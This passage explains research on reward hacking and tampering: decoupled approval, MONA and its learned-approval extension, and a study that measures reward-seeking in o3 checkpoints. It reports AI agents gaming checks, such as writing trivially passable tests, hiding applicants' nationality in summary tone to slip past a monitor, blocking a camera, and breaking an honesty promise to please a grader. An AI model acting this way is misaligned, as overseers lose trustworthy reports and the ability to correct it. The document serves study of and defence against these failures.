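Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves a 0 but adds 10 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 points to the overseer's rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

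The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(*k*) be the honest rating of the rated action *k*, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

Here π(*k*) is the probability that the agent chooses *k*, and ∇ log π(*k*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. The last factor is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so no change can make every action more likely. The tampering term is therefore also zero. The average of *c* ∇ log π(*k*) splits into two factors only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

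In experiments in a 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well. The guarantee assumes tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades the overseer to like one particular action. Decoupling also doesn't correct the predictor's mistakes, since the harmful action from the worked case would score 0.9 whether or not the agent had just taken it.

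In the running example, decoupling would mean drawing a second action for each of the 100 sampled cases and having the overseer spend the two hours on that action instead of the first. The number of evaluations would stay the same, but the overseer would have to judge an action that nobody carried out.

### Training one step at a time

An agent can also earn a high score through a series of steps that look harmless individually, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call multi-step reward hacking. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards an action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step.

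They compared the two methods in three settings.

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Simple tests that were easy to pass, and bad code | Lower training scores, but better code on independent tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
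| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan data, nationality perfectly predicted the decision that earned a reward, so a model had a strong incentive to use it in ways a monitor would miss. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

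The overseer must base approval on how good a plan looks beforehand, not on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues scored a loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the reward hacking returned. The approval can come from a process as slow as a research project. MONA therefore suits deliberated judgments, although the overseer can't use hindsight.

MONA doesn't stop a trick that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that puzzled top players until after the game. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

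With millions of steps to approve, a developer would have to predict the overseer's approval too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera setting, a small grid world. Two simple classifiers learned to predict whether an action was part of intended behavior or hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
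|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval prevented hacking, but the agent rarely completed the task, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the hacking back, so the experiment doesn't show that predicted approval is safe.

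### Learning to please the grader

The remedies so far assume that a system exploits the predictor's errors because training happened to reward doing so. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward. Such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one behavior and users or developers who want the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If both copies do what their documents describe the grader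 as rewarding, the model is following the grader's preference over that of the users or developers.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

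| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, also rose during training. Their choices between users, developers and a control authority changed much less. The researchers then measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

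The results cover coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. But they weaken the expectation that failures will be graceful. Christiano's agent predicts what the overseer would say after careful thought, while a model trained against a predictor may learn to aim for a favorable verdict from the predictor itself. The two act the same way until the predictor is wrong. A developer could run the same test on a lecture recommender, using one set of documents that describes the predictor as favoring confident speakers and the overseers as favoring careful sourcing, and another set that describes the reverse.
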